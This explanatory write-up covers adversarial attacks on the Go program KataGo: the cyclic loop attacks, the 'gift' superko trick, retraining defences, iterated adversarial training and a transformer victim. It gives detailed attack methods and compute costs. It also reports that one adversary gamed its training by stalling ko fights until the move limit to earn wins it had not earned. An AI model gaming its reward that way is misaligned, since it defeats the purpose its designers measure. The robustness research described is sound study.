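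The same paper defines a "soft trap" as a position, reached by a player's wrong move, from which the opponent can force a large advantage within a set number of moves. Of 50 games between chess grandmasters, 52% contained at least one point where a player risked falling into one. Ramanujan and colleagues thought that differences like this between chess and Go might help explain why this kind of search worked well in Go but poorly in chess. The cyclic adversary creates deep traps of this kind in Go.

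In some games, more search can make decisions worse. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) constructs a family of artificial games in which this happens under a wide range of conditions. KataGo's results on loops don't follow that pattern overall, although it briefly lost the right answer in one position.

People often don't need to search for the capture. A participant in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* gave the example of two groups racing to capture each other, one with 23 liberties and the other with 22. A human player applies the rule that the group with more liberties usually wins, instead of reading 23 moves ahead. KataGo's network seems to have learned something that usually gives the same answer as such rules. When it gives the wrong answer, the search has to work out the race move by move.

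This also matters in positions without loops. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example of problem 120 in Igo Hatsuyōron, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. In this famous whole-board problem, one side has more than a dozen connected stones in atari, but the other side loses a larger race if it captures them too early. Wu says programs trained only on normal play are "basically hopeless" at it, because the network badly misjudges this very rare situation. He trained a version of KataGo specifically on the problem, and within about half a week it was finding moves he had not seen in earlier analyses.

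Better judgment should also make search more useful against loops. Consistent with this, *Beyond the Board* (2024) later reported that a new adversary won 65% of its games against the retrained December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536.

### Longer traps for stronger opponents

When Pelrine looked at the games KataGo lost with ten million visits, its decisive mistakes seemed to come earlier than in the games with less search. To check this, the researchers randomly selected 25 wins by the older adversary against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 by the fully trained adversary against KataGo at ten million. In each game, they found the last move at which KataGo could have won and counted the moves from there to the capture of the loop. The count assumed the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves KataGo had played.

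The traps averaged 6.36 moves against the weaker search and 8.36 against the stronger one. If the true averages were equal, a difference at least this large would arise about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014). Six of the 25 traps against the weaker search were three moves long, while none against the stronger search was shorter than five.

Wang and colleagues think the adversary probably learned to set longer traps while training against stronger searches. They acknowledge that the traps in KataGo's losses could also be longer because KataGo at ten million visits escapes the shorter ones and wins those games. They argue that this effect can't be large, because the adversary still wins most of the time.

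That seems too confident. The adversary lost 28% of its games at ten million visits, which would be seven games in a sample of 25. If the stronger search had foiled the seven shortest traps in the weaker-search sample, the other 18 would have averaged about 7.6 moves. In this extreme case, selection alone would explain more than half of the difference.

The adversary's training history is better evidence that it adapted, because its traps became longer as it learned to beat KataGo with search. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that once the adversary could reliably beat KataGo at 4,096 visits, it needed only a little more training data to beat deeper searches, although each game took more and more computation to generate. Search made the attack much harder to discover, but more search added much less protection once the adversary could hide its traps well enough.

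### More search for the adversary

The adversary gains little from searching more. Against the patched 2022 network searching with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits. Using more than 600 didn't improve its results and may have worsened them. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the attack doesn't depend on looking further ahead. The adversary's inaccurate model of KataGo may also limit the benefit of more search.

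Tseng and colleagues tested whether three adversaries trained against later networks won only because they searched more than their victims, which used 512 visits. The adversaries won between 13% and 29% of their games with no search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits, an eighth of what their victims used.

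## KataGo retrains against the attack, December 2022 onwards

KataGo may misjudge loops partly because they almost never come up in its practice games, so David Wu began adding some to those games in mid-December 2022. The original adversary gradually stopped winning. Researchers then trained new adversaries against the retrained networks. Three won with new versions of the cyclic attack, and a fourth won with a trick that involves no loop.

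### Practice games that start with a loop

KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that rarely come up otherwise, as Tseng and colleagues report. Wu had already used this method to teach it the Flying Dagger opening. To train it against the cyclic attack, he added hand-written positions in which the attack was under way. Wang and colleagues put the initial share of self-play games starting from these positions at 0.08%. Wu kept the share small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

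KataGo plays both sides from such a position to the end and learns from the game as it does from any other. Nobody labels the loop or the move that would save it.

Wu had previously lacked examples. In a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, he wrote that the adversary made it much easier to generate lots of them and described the retraining as a "very early experiment". As online players found other kinds of loop that KataGo misjudged, the training set grew to include them, and the share of games rose to a few tenths of a percent.

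In the thread that RobertJasiek started after Pelrine's wins, Wu reported early on that the newest network had improved a lot, but mainly in positions a few moves before the capture. He thought it was "still quite exploitable" by an attacker who made the loop's capture unavoidable much earlier, and expected the learning to "propagate backward" over several generations of networks.

At first, search can correct the network only in positions from which it can reach the capture. Once the network evaluates those late positions properly, a search that starts a few moves earlier can use the corrected estimates, and training on that search improves the network's evaluation of the earlier positions. Until then, both sides in a practice game may ignore the loop, so the result is weak evidence of whether it was in danger. The network's errors in the long traps that the adversary had learned to set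 against deep searches are therefore among the last that this kind of training corrects.

### The original adversary stops winning

KataGo needed several hundred million training steps to sharply reduce the original adversary's win rate. By May 2023, after five months of retraining, the adversary won only 119 of 2,050 games (5.8%) against the newest 60-block network without search, and none of 50 when that network searched with 32 visits.

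Fifty games is a small sample. If the adversary's true win rate had still been 5.8%, it would have lost all fifty about one time in twenty. But it had won every test game against the 2022 network without search, so the retraining clearly worked against this adversary.

This opponent was frozen, but a real attacker can keep training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary against retrained networks for another 1,155 GPU-days. It then won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 (17.5%), a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing loops, though it set them up slightly differently.

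After the retraining, the attack needed more training to succeed. An adversary trained from scratch had reached a 94% win rate against the patched 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Against the retrained network, a similar amount of training on top of the adversary's earlier training produced half that win rate. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with much more retraining, exploiting KataGo could require too much compute to be practical.

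### Chasing KataGo's releases

Tseng and colleagues tested that hope on the December 2023 network, which had a newer, more efficient design and had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network.

The continuous adversary began as the adversary that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned, and was trained for a further 1,098 GPU-days. It got its name because its victim was repeatedly replaced with KataGo's latest release, from August to December 2023. It won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, although it had trained only against much shallower searches.

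The new adversary's loops varied much less than the original's, and the stones inside them were arranged almost the same way every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had left fewer ways to attack KataGo, so the adversary had to keep to a narrow one that worked. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, shows one of its wins at 65,536 visits. The arrangement inside the loop was complete by move 122, KataGo had its last chance to save the loop at move 210, and the adversary captured it at move 217.

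Another adversary won 36% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against any of KataGo's retrained networks. Tseng and colleagues had trained it to beat a network that they had hardened themselves. So an attacker didn't need to study this particular network to find a weakness in it.

### The gift attack

Further training of an adversary that already makes loops tends to find more loops and little else. For a second attack on the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues therefore went back to an early version of the original adversary, from before it had settled on loops, and trained it for 1,697 GPU-days. In total, this adversary's training used about 6% as much compute as the network's own.

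The adversary first learned to exploit the training set-up. Training games stopped after 900 moves, and the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag out ko fights until the limit, which could give it wins in positions it would have lost had play continued. The researchers began counting such games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%. They then penalized these games more heavily than the worst normal defeat, and the stalling stopped.

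The adversary eventually learned to get KataGo to give away two stones. Go players call the underlying pattern "sending two, returning one". In a simple invented example, the adversary has a group with one eye, which is dead unless it gets a second. Three points in a row, A, B and C, are next to that eye. KataGo has a stone on B, while A and C are empty. The adversary's stones fill all the other points next to A and B, and KataGo's stones fill all the other points next to C.

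KataGo can keep the group dead by connecting its stone at C, if the adversary ever threatens it. Instead, the following happens:

1. KataGo plays A. Its stones on A and B now have only one liberty between them, at C.
2. The adversary plays C and captures both stones. Its own stone on C has a single liberty, at B.
3. KataGo would like to play B and capture that stone. But this would leave one KataGo stone on B, with A and C empty, exactly as before step 1. Positional superko forbids that, so KataGo has to play elsewhere.
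4. The adversary plays B. This connects its stone on C to the rest of the group and turns A into a second eye, so the group is alive.

KataGo's first move is pointless even without the superko rule, because recapturing would only restore the position it started from. The network had trained with superko rules, and one of its inputs marks moves that superko forbids. That input can't mark the recapture in time to help, because the ban applies only after the adversary has captured the two stones.

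KataGo's one way out after step 2 is to make a threat elsewhere that the adversary has to answer. The two extra stones change the board, so the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. The adversary therefore needs a position where KataGo has few such threats.

One game in *Positional adversarial training* shows how the adversary sets up the gift of two stones. By move 24, KataGo, playing White with 512 visits, estimates its chance of winning at 98%. Around moves 117 and 127, the adversary places stones inside KataGo's territory, where correct play would eventually capture them. KataGo first offers two stones at move 206, which does no harm, and then repeats the mistake several times there and on the left side.

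At move 263 the adversary makes an eye at the top, and after that another gift there would let its group live. KataGo gives one at move 344. The adversary captures at move 345, superko prevents KataGo from recapturing, and the group gets its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left at move 366 and loses by 10.5 points.

The gift adversary won 91% of its games when the network used 512 visits, which is well above the superhuman threshold. Its win rate fell sharply once the network used more than 1,024 visits. The gift attack is much less powerful than the cyclic attack because the damage comes within a few moves of the gift, so a somewhat deeper search finds it. In the cyclic attack, the capture of the loop can be almost any number of moves ahead.

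This weakness matters mainly because Wu's explanation of the cyclic attack, double counting round a loop, can't account for it. Training that taught KataGo to judge every loop correctly would still have left it. The retraining probably didn't cause the weakness, because Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. The adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, but Wu thought this was more likely because it had specialised in leading the December 2023 network into those positions than because the weakness was new.

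### A bigger loop beats the May 2024 network

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to KataGo's training. This time KataGo learned faster. The continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3% against the May 2024 one. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200.

Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and fine-tuned it against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, the adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising, but they stopped training because generating games against deeper searches was starting to take too much compute.

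The big adversary is named for its loops, which are larger than the original ones, and oblong. In one game at 65,536 visits, it starts with a wide framework that opens towards the centre, and has filled out its inner group by move 63. It begins to surround KataGo's stones in earnest only around move 129. KataGo completes the loop itself at move 198, which makes the loop's capture unavoidable, and loses the stones at move 233.

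The attacks on KataGo's own networks now look like this. The last column gives the additional training that each adversary received, after starting from an earlier one:

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins | Further GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,697 |
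| December 2023 | Cyclic (continuous) | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Cyclic (continuous) | 65,536 | 27% | 1,098 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic (big) | 4,096 | 75% | 293 |
| May 2024 | Cyclic (big) | 65,536 | 56% | 293 |

Tseng and colleagues report in their introduction that fine-tuning the original adversary brought its win rate against the defended KataGo from 0% back up to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. This figure is more striking than those in the table, but they don't specify there which KataGo network was tested or how much it searched.

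The training compute suggests that the 92% win rate was against the May 2024 network. The big adversary took 1,448 GPU-days of training beyond the original adversary (1,155 plus 293). That is 7.9% of the roughly 18,400 GPU-days KataGo took to get from its last network before the retraining to the May 2024 network. The same ratio is about 22% for the continuous adversary and about 41% for the attack on the May 2023 network. The big adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits, so the 92% is probably its win rate at some lower setting and shouldn't be read as the win rate against KataGo at its strongest.

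The 8% figure compares the attack with all of KataGo's training over those 17 months, and nearly all of those 18,400 GPU-days went into ordinary self-play. If three games in a thousand started from attack positions and took about as much compute as other games, the defence itself used roughly 55 GPU-days. The attack therefore used many times more compute than the practice games meant to stop it.

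### Which attacks a person could repeat

Pelrine studied the game records of all three adversaries from Tseng and colleagues' work on KataGo's retrained networks, then tried to win by hand with the same methods. He always played against the December 2023 network, even when copying the big adversary, so that he could compare how hard the attacks were to carry out.

| Attack | Date of win | KataGo's visits | Attempts |
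|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | March 2024 | 1 (no search) | Several failed at 256 and 512 visits |
| Continuous | May 2024 | 512 | More than 20 |
| Big | July 2024 | 4,096 | Won on the third |

Pelrine could easily get KataGo to offer the gift when it played without search. It was harder to keep the score close enough for the gift to decide the game, and some early attempts failed because he was still behind after receiving one. In the game he won, he prepared three places for a gift. KataGo gave him gifts at moves 193 and 215, which brought two dead groups back to life, and it resigned soon afterwards.

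At 256 and 512 visits, he could still set up the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones. His explanation is that the attack works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that part of the board closely enough to find what comes next. KataGo plays valuable moves elsewhere if there are any, and otherwise concentrates its search on the spot where the gift would be and finds the danger. The adversary can presumably balance the whole board more precisely than a person, because it can consult KataGo's network.

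The continuous adversary was the hardest to copy. Pelrine reproduced its distinctive arrangement inside the loop, but KataGo kept saving its stones in time. He finally succeeded with move 277, which filled one of the loop's liberties and also threatened to cut off a "tail" of stones attached to it.

If KataGo had connected the tail, it would have lost the entire loop. It played elsewhere, and Pelrine captured the tail at move 279. KataGo could still have saved the loop by capturing part of the group inside it, and would have kept a considerable lead. It played elsewhere again, and after Pelrine's next move the loop could no longer escape. Pelrine suspects the threat worked because capturing the tail was valuable in itself, so the move looked natural even to a player who was not trying to capture the loop. KataGo also gets the critical move wrong with 4,096 visits.

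Pelrine found the big adversary's method much easier. A large loop is simple to aim for, and the main difficulty was making the inner group big without letting KataGo invade it or connect the loop to its other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so KataGo would have to look further ahead to find a way out. At move 142 KataGo made an eye for the loop, which was odd because there were still points to take elsewhere and the loop had many ways to run. It may have been reacting to the danger, but it then let Pelrine wall the loop in and missed its last chance at move 232.

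So a strong amateur could still beat KataGo after a year of retraining, even at 4,096 visits. But these were isolated wins, none of them against the May 2024 network, by a player who had spent years studying the weakness or its results. He had won 14 of 15 games against an earlier KataGo.

### What the retraining gained

The retraining reliably stopped adversaries KataGo had already faced and did not weaken its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, with just 64 visits, would be rated around 3,951 and 3,967 on the scale used for professionals. The highest human rating at the time was 3,877.

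Retraining also ended the attackers' near-certain wins. Against the retrained networks, no adversary matched the original adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits, and KataGo began to benefit from extra search at much lower visit counts.

There is much less evidence that continued retraining kept making KataGo safer. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much retraining as the May 2023 network, yet the attackers' best win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. The further training needed for a successful attack didn't increase either, and the last attack needed by far the least.

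These comparisons are rough because both the networks and the adversaries changed each time. The big adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the continuous adversary's 27%, so some of the rise reflects a better attack. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary had learned a narrow method that was hard to improve, and that its slow curriculum held it back. They don't think the December 2023 network was harder to exploit than its successor. Even so, by mid-2024 no evidence supported Wang and colleagues' hope that more retraining would make attacks too expensive.

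The mistakes also remained simple by human standards. Tseng and colleagues point out that in all the cyclic attacks, a person in KataGo's place could capture the stones inside the loop before the loop itself was in danger. Those stones have few liberties and can't be defended. A player who understands this can apply it to an oblong loop as easily as a square one, but KataGo, which had trained on many examples of loops by then, still lost to one of a different shape.

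### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo already had a stronger one. The first network in a larger, 28-block series appears in KataGo's training log on 2 May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left this series out because running it would have required merging a newer version of KataGo into their own modified one.

In March 2026 a contributor, hzy, released a stronger 28-block network, trained mostly on KataGo's public data with a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). In April hzy and the company ZhiziGo released a 40-block network, which KataGo began using to generate self-play games. KataGo's transformer networks came out later that year. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the game-analysis site AI Sensei, promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights" but doesn't mention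 loops. KaTrain, a free program for studying Go with KataGo, has since updated to KataGo 1.18.1.

KataGo's newer networks have also had more time to learn about loops. The latest one listed on the training site in 2026 had used about 5.9 billion rows of training data, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. Counting only data added since December 2022, the newer network had used about 2.3 times as much. If the share of games with attack positions has stayed the same, training on those positions has grown by the same factor.

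The project still tries to fix KataGo's misjudgments case by case. Lantz's *go lives* describes players on a computer Go chat server collecting positions that KataGo gets wrong, so that it can train on them. An April 2025 note in KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions in passing that Go networks in general are weaker than usual in positions with very large groups or capturing races, both of which cyclic attacks rely on.

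No published adversary appears to have been trained against the newer networks, which are the 28-block series, the 2026 40-block network and KataGo's transformers. Their higher ratings don't show that they can withstand an attack, because those ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, which aren't trained to set these traps. All three retrained networks that researchers did attack lost to a freshly trained adversary, so it is safest to assume that the current ones would too, though nobody has measured how much training the adversary would need.

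## Repeated rounds of training and a different network, 2024 onwards

David Wu limited KataGo's practice against loops to a few games in a thousand so that the program would stay strong in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues also tested two more drastic defences. They put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence, and they trained a new Go program whose network doesn't use convolution. New adversaries beat both programs, again by capturing loops.

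### Three standards of robustness

No defence can guarantee that a Go program never loses, because a stronger player could beat it by playing well. Tseng and colleagues therefore judge their defences by three narrower standards.

A program is human-robust if nobody can get it to lose through a blunder that a person would avoid. In the formal definition, an observer who knows everything can ask a person of ordinary skill to choose some of the program's moves. The person gets no hint of what is coming. If the person would consistently do much better than the program, the program isn't human-robust. The observer picks the moments because the person would otherwise have to predict where the program goes wrong.

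The person must also make the better moves on purpose, so the needless captures that sometimes save a beginner's group by accident don't count.

Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. If $w_b$ is again the share of games that adversary $b$ wins against a program $\pi$, and $s$ is the win rate that counts as success, it is

$$C_s(\pi) = \min_b\,\{\text{training cost of } b \;:\; w_b \ge s\}$$

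The minimum covers only adversaries that use no more computation per move than the program does. For a success rate of 50%, it can't exceed the computation used to train the program, because a second copy would win half the games. It therefore makes sense to give an attack's training computation as a percentage of the victim's. Experiments can only set an upper limit on the minimum, since there may be an undiscovered attack that takes less.

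Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as the program searches more. For comparison, the researchers let the program play a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, it isn't correcting the program's mistakes well.

None of the defended programs is human-robust, because an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time. Each program also needs more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat a copy of itself. The results on training compute are mixed.

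### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Iterated adversarial training started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. The victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising.
2. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of the improved victim, until it won most of its games at a chosen level of search or had used up its budget.

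The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so about a tenth of its new data came from games against the adversary. In trial runs, a much larger share had often weakened its ordinary play, and a smaller share had made it slower to learn to defend against the attack.

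KataGo's official retraining uses positions written by hand. Training by playing the adversary directly takes more games, but it doesn't require anyone who knows Go well enough to write the positions.

In every round the adversary found another way to capture a loop:

| Round | Victim's GPU-days | Adversary's GPU-days | What changed in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Small living group inside a loop that has an eye |
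| 2 | 16 | 439 | Very large inner group and a larger loop |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | Smaller loop, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Adversary claims territory first, then lets the victim invade it |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | Larger loop |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | Little change |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Inner group contains kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | Usually one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Small, diamond-shaped inner group |
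| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the victims to defend against them. Most of the gap comes from the number of training steps, which was 14 times higher for the adversaries, and each of their steps also took about 30% more computation. An adversary has to discover a new trick, while a victim only has to learn to answer one it sees in game after game. The adversary also trains first against a victim that barely searches and then against deeper and deeper searches, which increase the computation needed for every game.

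In round 4 the researchers first trained the adversary against an unfinished version of the victim, and they think skipping this would have saved 420 GPU-days. Even without those days, the attacks would have used more than 16 times as much computing time as the defences.

The researchers then played every adversary against every victim at several levels of search. The resulting grid shows whether either side had forgotten how to beat its earlier opponents. In outline, its first few rows and columns look like this when the victims use 16 visits:

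| | Original adversary | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Adversary wins | Adversary wins | Adversary wins |
| Victim 1 | Victim wins | Adversary wins | Adversary wins |
| Victim 2 | Victim wins | Victim wins | Adversary wins |

Whichever side trained more recently usually wins. This is encouraging in one way, because it means the victims could usually still stop old attacks after learning to stop a new one. They could have forgotten the old attacks instead, and the two sides might then have repeated the same cycle. The victims probably kept their defences because their training data still included games from every earlier round. The adversaries' data didn't include those games, but their new methods generally worked against the old victims too.

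With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training against, but it rarely reached 100%. In round 1 the victim's win rate stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, and another 47 GPU-days didn't bring it to 100%.

The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their victims once those victims used 16 visits or more. The ninth adversary beat all of these victims, even at 4,096 visits, so they had not become robust. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. If so, the victims in the following rounds were training against poor attacks and may have learned little from them.

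The ninth adversary was the real test of the defence, because no victim had trained against it. It won 59% of its games against the final victim when the victim searched with 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits, although it had trained only against searches of up to 512. Training it and all its predecessors took 26% as much computation as training the final victim, a total that includes the computation used to train the adversaries the victim had practised against.

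The extra training also made the final victim slightly worse at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, it is about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network and loses 66% of their games. It is still far stronger than any person.

### A fresh attack on the final victim

The ninth adversary had trained against a long series of partly defended victims, which an outside attacker might never have access to. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final victim.

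One adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on loops. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, it won 81% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits. It had rediscovered the cyclic attack in a strange form. The researchers call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones one move from capture.

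This attack uses bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The shape is normally a safe connection, because if the opponent takes one of the points, the owner takes the other. The atari adversary gets the victim to build a long loop containing several bamboo joints, surrounds the loop, and then threatens to cut one of the joints. The victim makes the natural connection, which uses up a liberty the whole group needed, and the adversary captures the group on the next move. Almost any other move would have avoided immediate capture, and the victim could have saved the group by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

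Training for the other adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and took only 211 more GPU-days. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits. It opens by passing several times. When it plays Black, this should lose at once because White could also pass and win through komi, but a KataGo setting prevented the victim from doing so. With the setting off, the attack fails when the adversary plays Black, though the researchers expect that training with the setting off would have produced some other cyclic attack.

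Both attacks usually fail against a deep search. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won only 4% of its games and the passing adversary 5%. The original adversary had won 97% against the 2022 network at that setting, so the nine rounds of training did make the network harder to beat. A new adversary trained with little compute can still beat the final victim at a superhuman setting, but none has yet beaten it consistently when it searches deeply.

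Reading much more into the failure at 4,096 visits would be risky. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a method that beat deep searches. The atari adversary's progress had levelled off when training stopped, but its results don't show whether it had reached a limit or was about to improve. The ninth adversary's wins at 65,536 visits prove that attacks on deep searches can succeed.

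The continuous adversary, which the researchers had trained against KataGo's official December 2023 network, is a better test of how far the defence generalised, because none of the nine-round victims had practised against it. The victims got better at beating it over the first four rounds but did not improve further in the later ones. By then they were mostly learning to stop the particular attacks they were training against.

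### Why researchers suspected convolution

The programs known to be vulnerable before 2024 had all trained by self-play, and their networks all used convolution, or probably did in the case of FineArt and Golaxy, whose code is secret. *Beyond the Board* explains that convolution was a suspected cause of the weakness because it processes information locally, and a large loop doesn't fit into a local view. Wu's account of counting errors that travel round a loop also pointed to convolution.

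A vision transformer handles the board differently. The version that Tseng and colleagues built cuts the board into squares of two by two points, which makes 100 patches once an extra row and column have been added. It turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. In each layer, every patch then collects information from all the others, a process called attention:

$$\text{information for patch } i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

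Here $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight it receives in the result for patch $i$. The weights for each patch $i$ add up to one. The network recalculates them for every board position by comparing the contents of the patches, so they can depend on what is on the board as well as where it is.

Attention can use information about a distant stone in a single layer, while convolution needs many layers. If the error comes from the locality of convolution, a transformer should process loops much more easily.

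### The transformer program

The researchers trained their transformer from scratch through self-play, starting with 4 layers and moving to 8 and then 16. They estimate that the training could have taken 563 GPU-days, about a fortieth of what the 2022 KataGo network took. It actually took 1,247 GPU-days because they ran the network in an unnecessarily slow number format.

Transformers seemed less suited to Go than convolutional networks. A small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison learned faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended up slightly stronger than the 8-layer one, which was five times as large.

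The 16-layer program still became very strong. The researchers estimate its rating at 3,863 on the scale used for professionals when it uses 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest human rating at the time. With 65,536 visits, the estimate rises to 3,974. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server and climbed as high as ninth place.

*Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games against professionals that support the estimate. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points. It then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening. Unlike KataGo, it had never practised that opening from special positions. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the program won by four points. Three games, one with an agreed restriction, aren't enough to tell whether the program is as strong as a top professional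 or slightly stronger, but they do show that it plays at a high professional level.

The original cyclic adversary had never played against a transformer. Without further training, it won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits, close to its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo.

Fine-tuning the adversary for 409 GPU-days raised its win rate to 78% against the transformer at 65,536 visits per move. Its attack puts the loop in the middle of a crowded board. In one game, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had finished its inner group by move 49. The transformer completed the loop around that group only at move 248. The transformer captured the inner group at move 255, but the adversary moved back into the empty space and built another. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save its loop, which the adversary captured at move 335.

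Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. This was the easiest of the attacks he copied in this project. He gave the groups around the loop plenty of liberties so that the program would have to detect the danger early. The program resigned at move 244.

Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times as much computation as training its victim, so the result is weak evidence about how little computation an attacker would need to beat a transformer. But it is strong evidence that convolution isn't the cause of the vulnerability. The same adversary also did very well against the small convolutional network, which it had never trained against, so it wasn't exploiting a weakness specific to transformers.

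The fine-tuned adversary also beat the transformer on smaller boards, down to 13 by 13, which is evidence against the explanation that 16 layers are too few to process a loop spread across a large board. The researchers then built an 11 by 11 position by hand in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After they broke the loop by changing one stone, its estimate fell to 1.7%. More search also corrected this error, since at 2,048 visits the transformer gave White only a 6.5% chance in the original position. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might still behave differently.

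The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and grew as the program became stronger, perhaps because the program stopped making the unnecessary defensive moves that had often saved the original adversary's weakest victim. The small convolutional network followed the same pattern but became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

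### Mixed networks and newer transformers

The transformer results show that a network can misjudge loops without convolution. They don't show that the choice of network makes no difference. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, found a large difference when they combined the two designs. (David Wu was not involved.)

Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks so that it can first pick out local shapes and then relate them across the board. The order of the blocks mattered a lot in tests on a 9 by 9 board. With two seconds per move, the best mixture won 60.8% of its games against a set of older KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional network and 39.9% for a pure transformer.

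For the full-sized board, Ju and colleagues trained a ten-block mixture and a ten-block convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. They took positions in which the loop was already on the board from 24 recorded games between the original cyclic adversary and KataGo. Each network played 720 games against the adversary, 30 from each position. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixture.

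ResTNet was also better at predicting which stones around the loop would survive, and at judging ladders. After the researchers added a small output trained to judge ladders, ResTNet got 80% right, compared with 59% for the convolutional network. Half the ladders in the test worked, so 59% isn't far above guessing.

This is good evidence that attention helps, but it is a much easier test than the ones KataGo faced. The adversary had learned to beat a different program and had no chance to adapt to ResTNet. KataGo's retrained networks also did well against old adversaries and then lost to new ones. Even without adaptation, the attack worked on ResTNet almost a quarter of the time.

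KataGo has since moved to transformers, which suggests that they suit Go better than the 2024 experiments implied. According to KataGo's training log, the first ones joined the main public training run in late August 2026. One of them is now the run's strongest reliably rated network, and according to a September update, training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' performance.

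These networks have had far more training than the 2024 transformer, and the public run's data, unlike the transformer's, include practice positions with loops. The earlier result therefore can't establish whether they are vulnerable, but it shows that a new design alone is no reason to think the problem has gone away.

### One weakness or many

Tseng and colleagues found that the attacks from all nine rounds are about equally difficult for a person to stop, but the victim programs needed new training for each variation.

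The writer Gwern, who had earlier suspected that convolution was the cause, conceded after the results that he seemed to have been wrong, but he noted that the attack on the transformer looked different from the others. He suggested that the gift and atari attacks might work by placing the disaster just far enough in the future that neither the network nor a modest search would detect it. He asked whether all the attacks had the same cause or exposed different faults.

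David Wu replied that the atari attack and the attack on the transformer are both still attacks on loops, and that people shouldn't make too much of the exact form. A vast number of different fights can arise around a loop. The loop can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. There may be kos, or a second loop inside the first. An adversary doesn't need to explore all of these. It finds one or two that work, more or less by chance, and then concentrates on them.

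Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, and professionals can study them for a lifetime without mastering them all. Wu thinks the difference is that self-play explores ordinary fights reasonably well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to loops. Many separate errors remain, including in positions that people find simple.

Wu's account fits the experiments well. Nine rounds of training left plenty of new variations for the next adversary to find. If the network had a single faulty rule about loops, training against one attack should have fixed most of the others. There is some carry-over between networks, since the ninth adversary also beat KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. But for defending a program, it is more realistic to treat the cyclic weakness as a large family of related errors.

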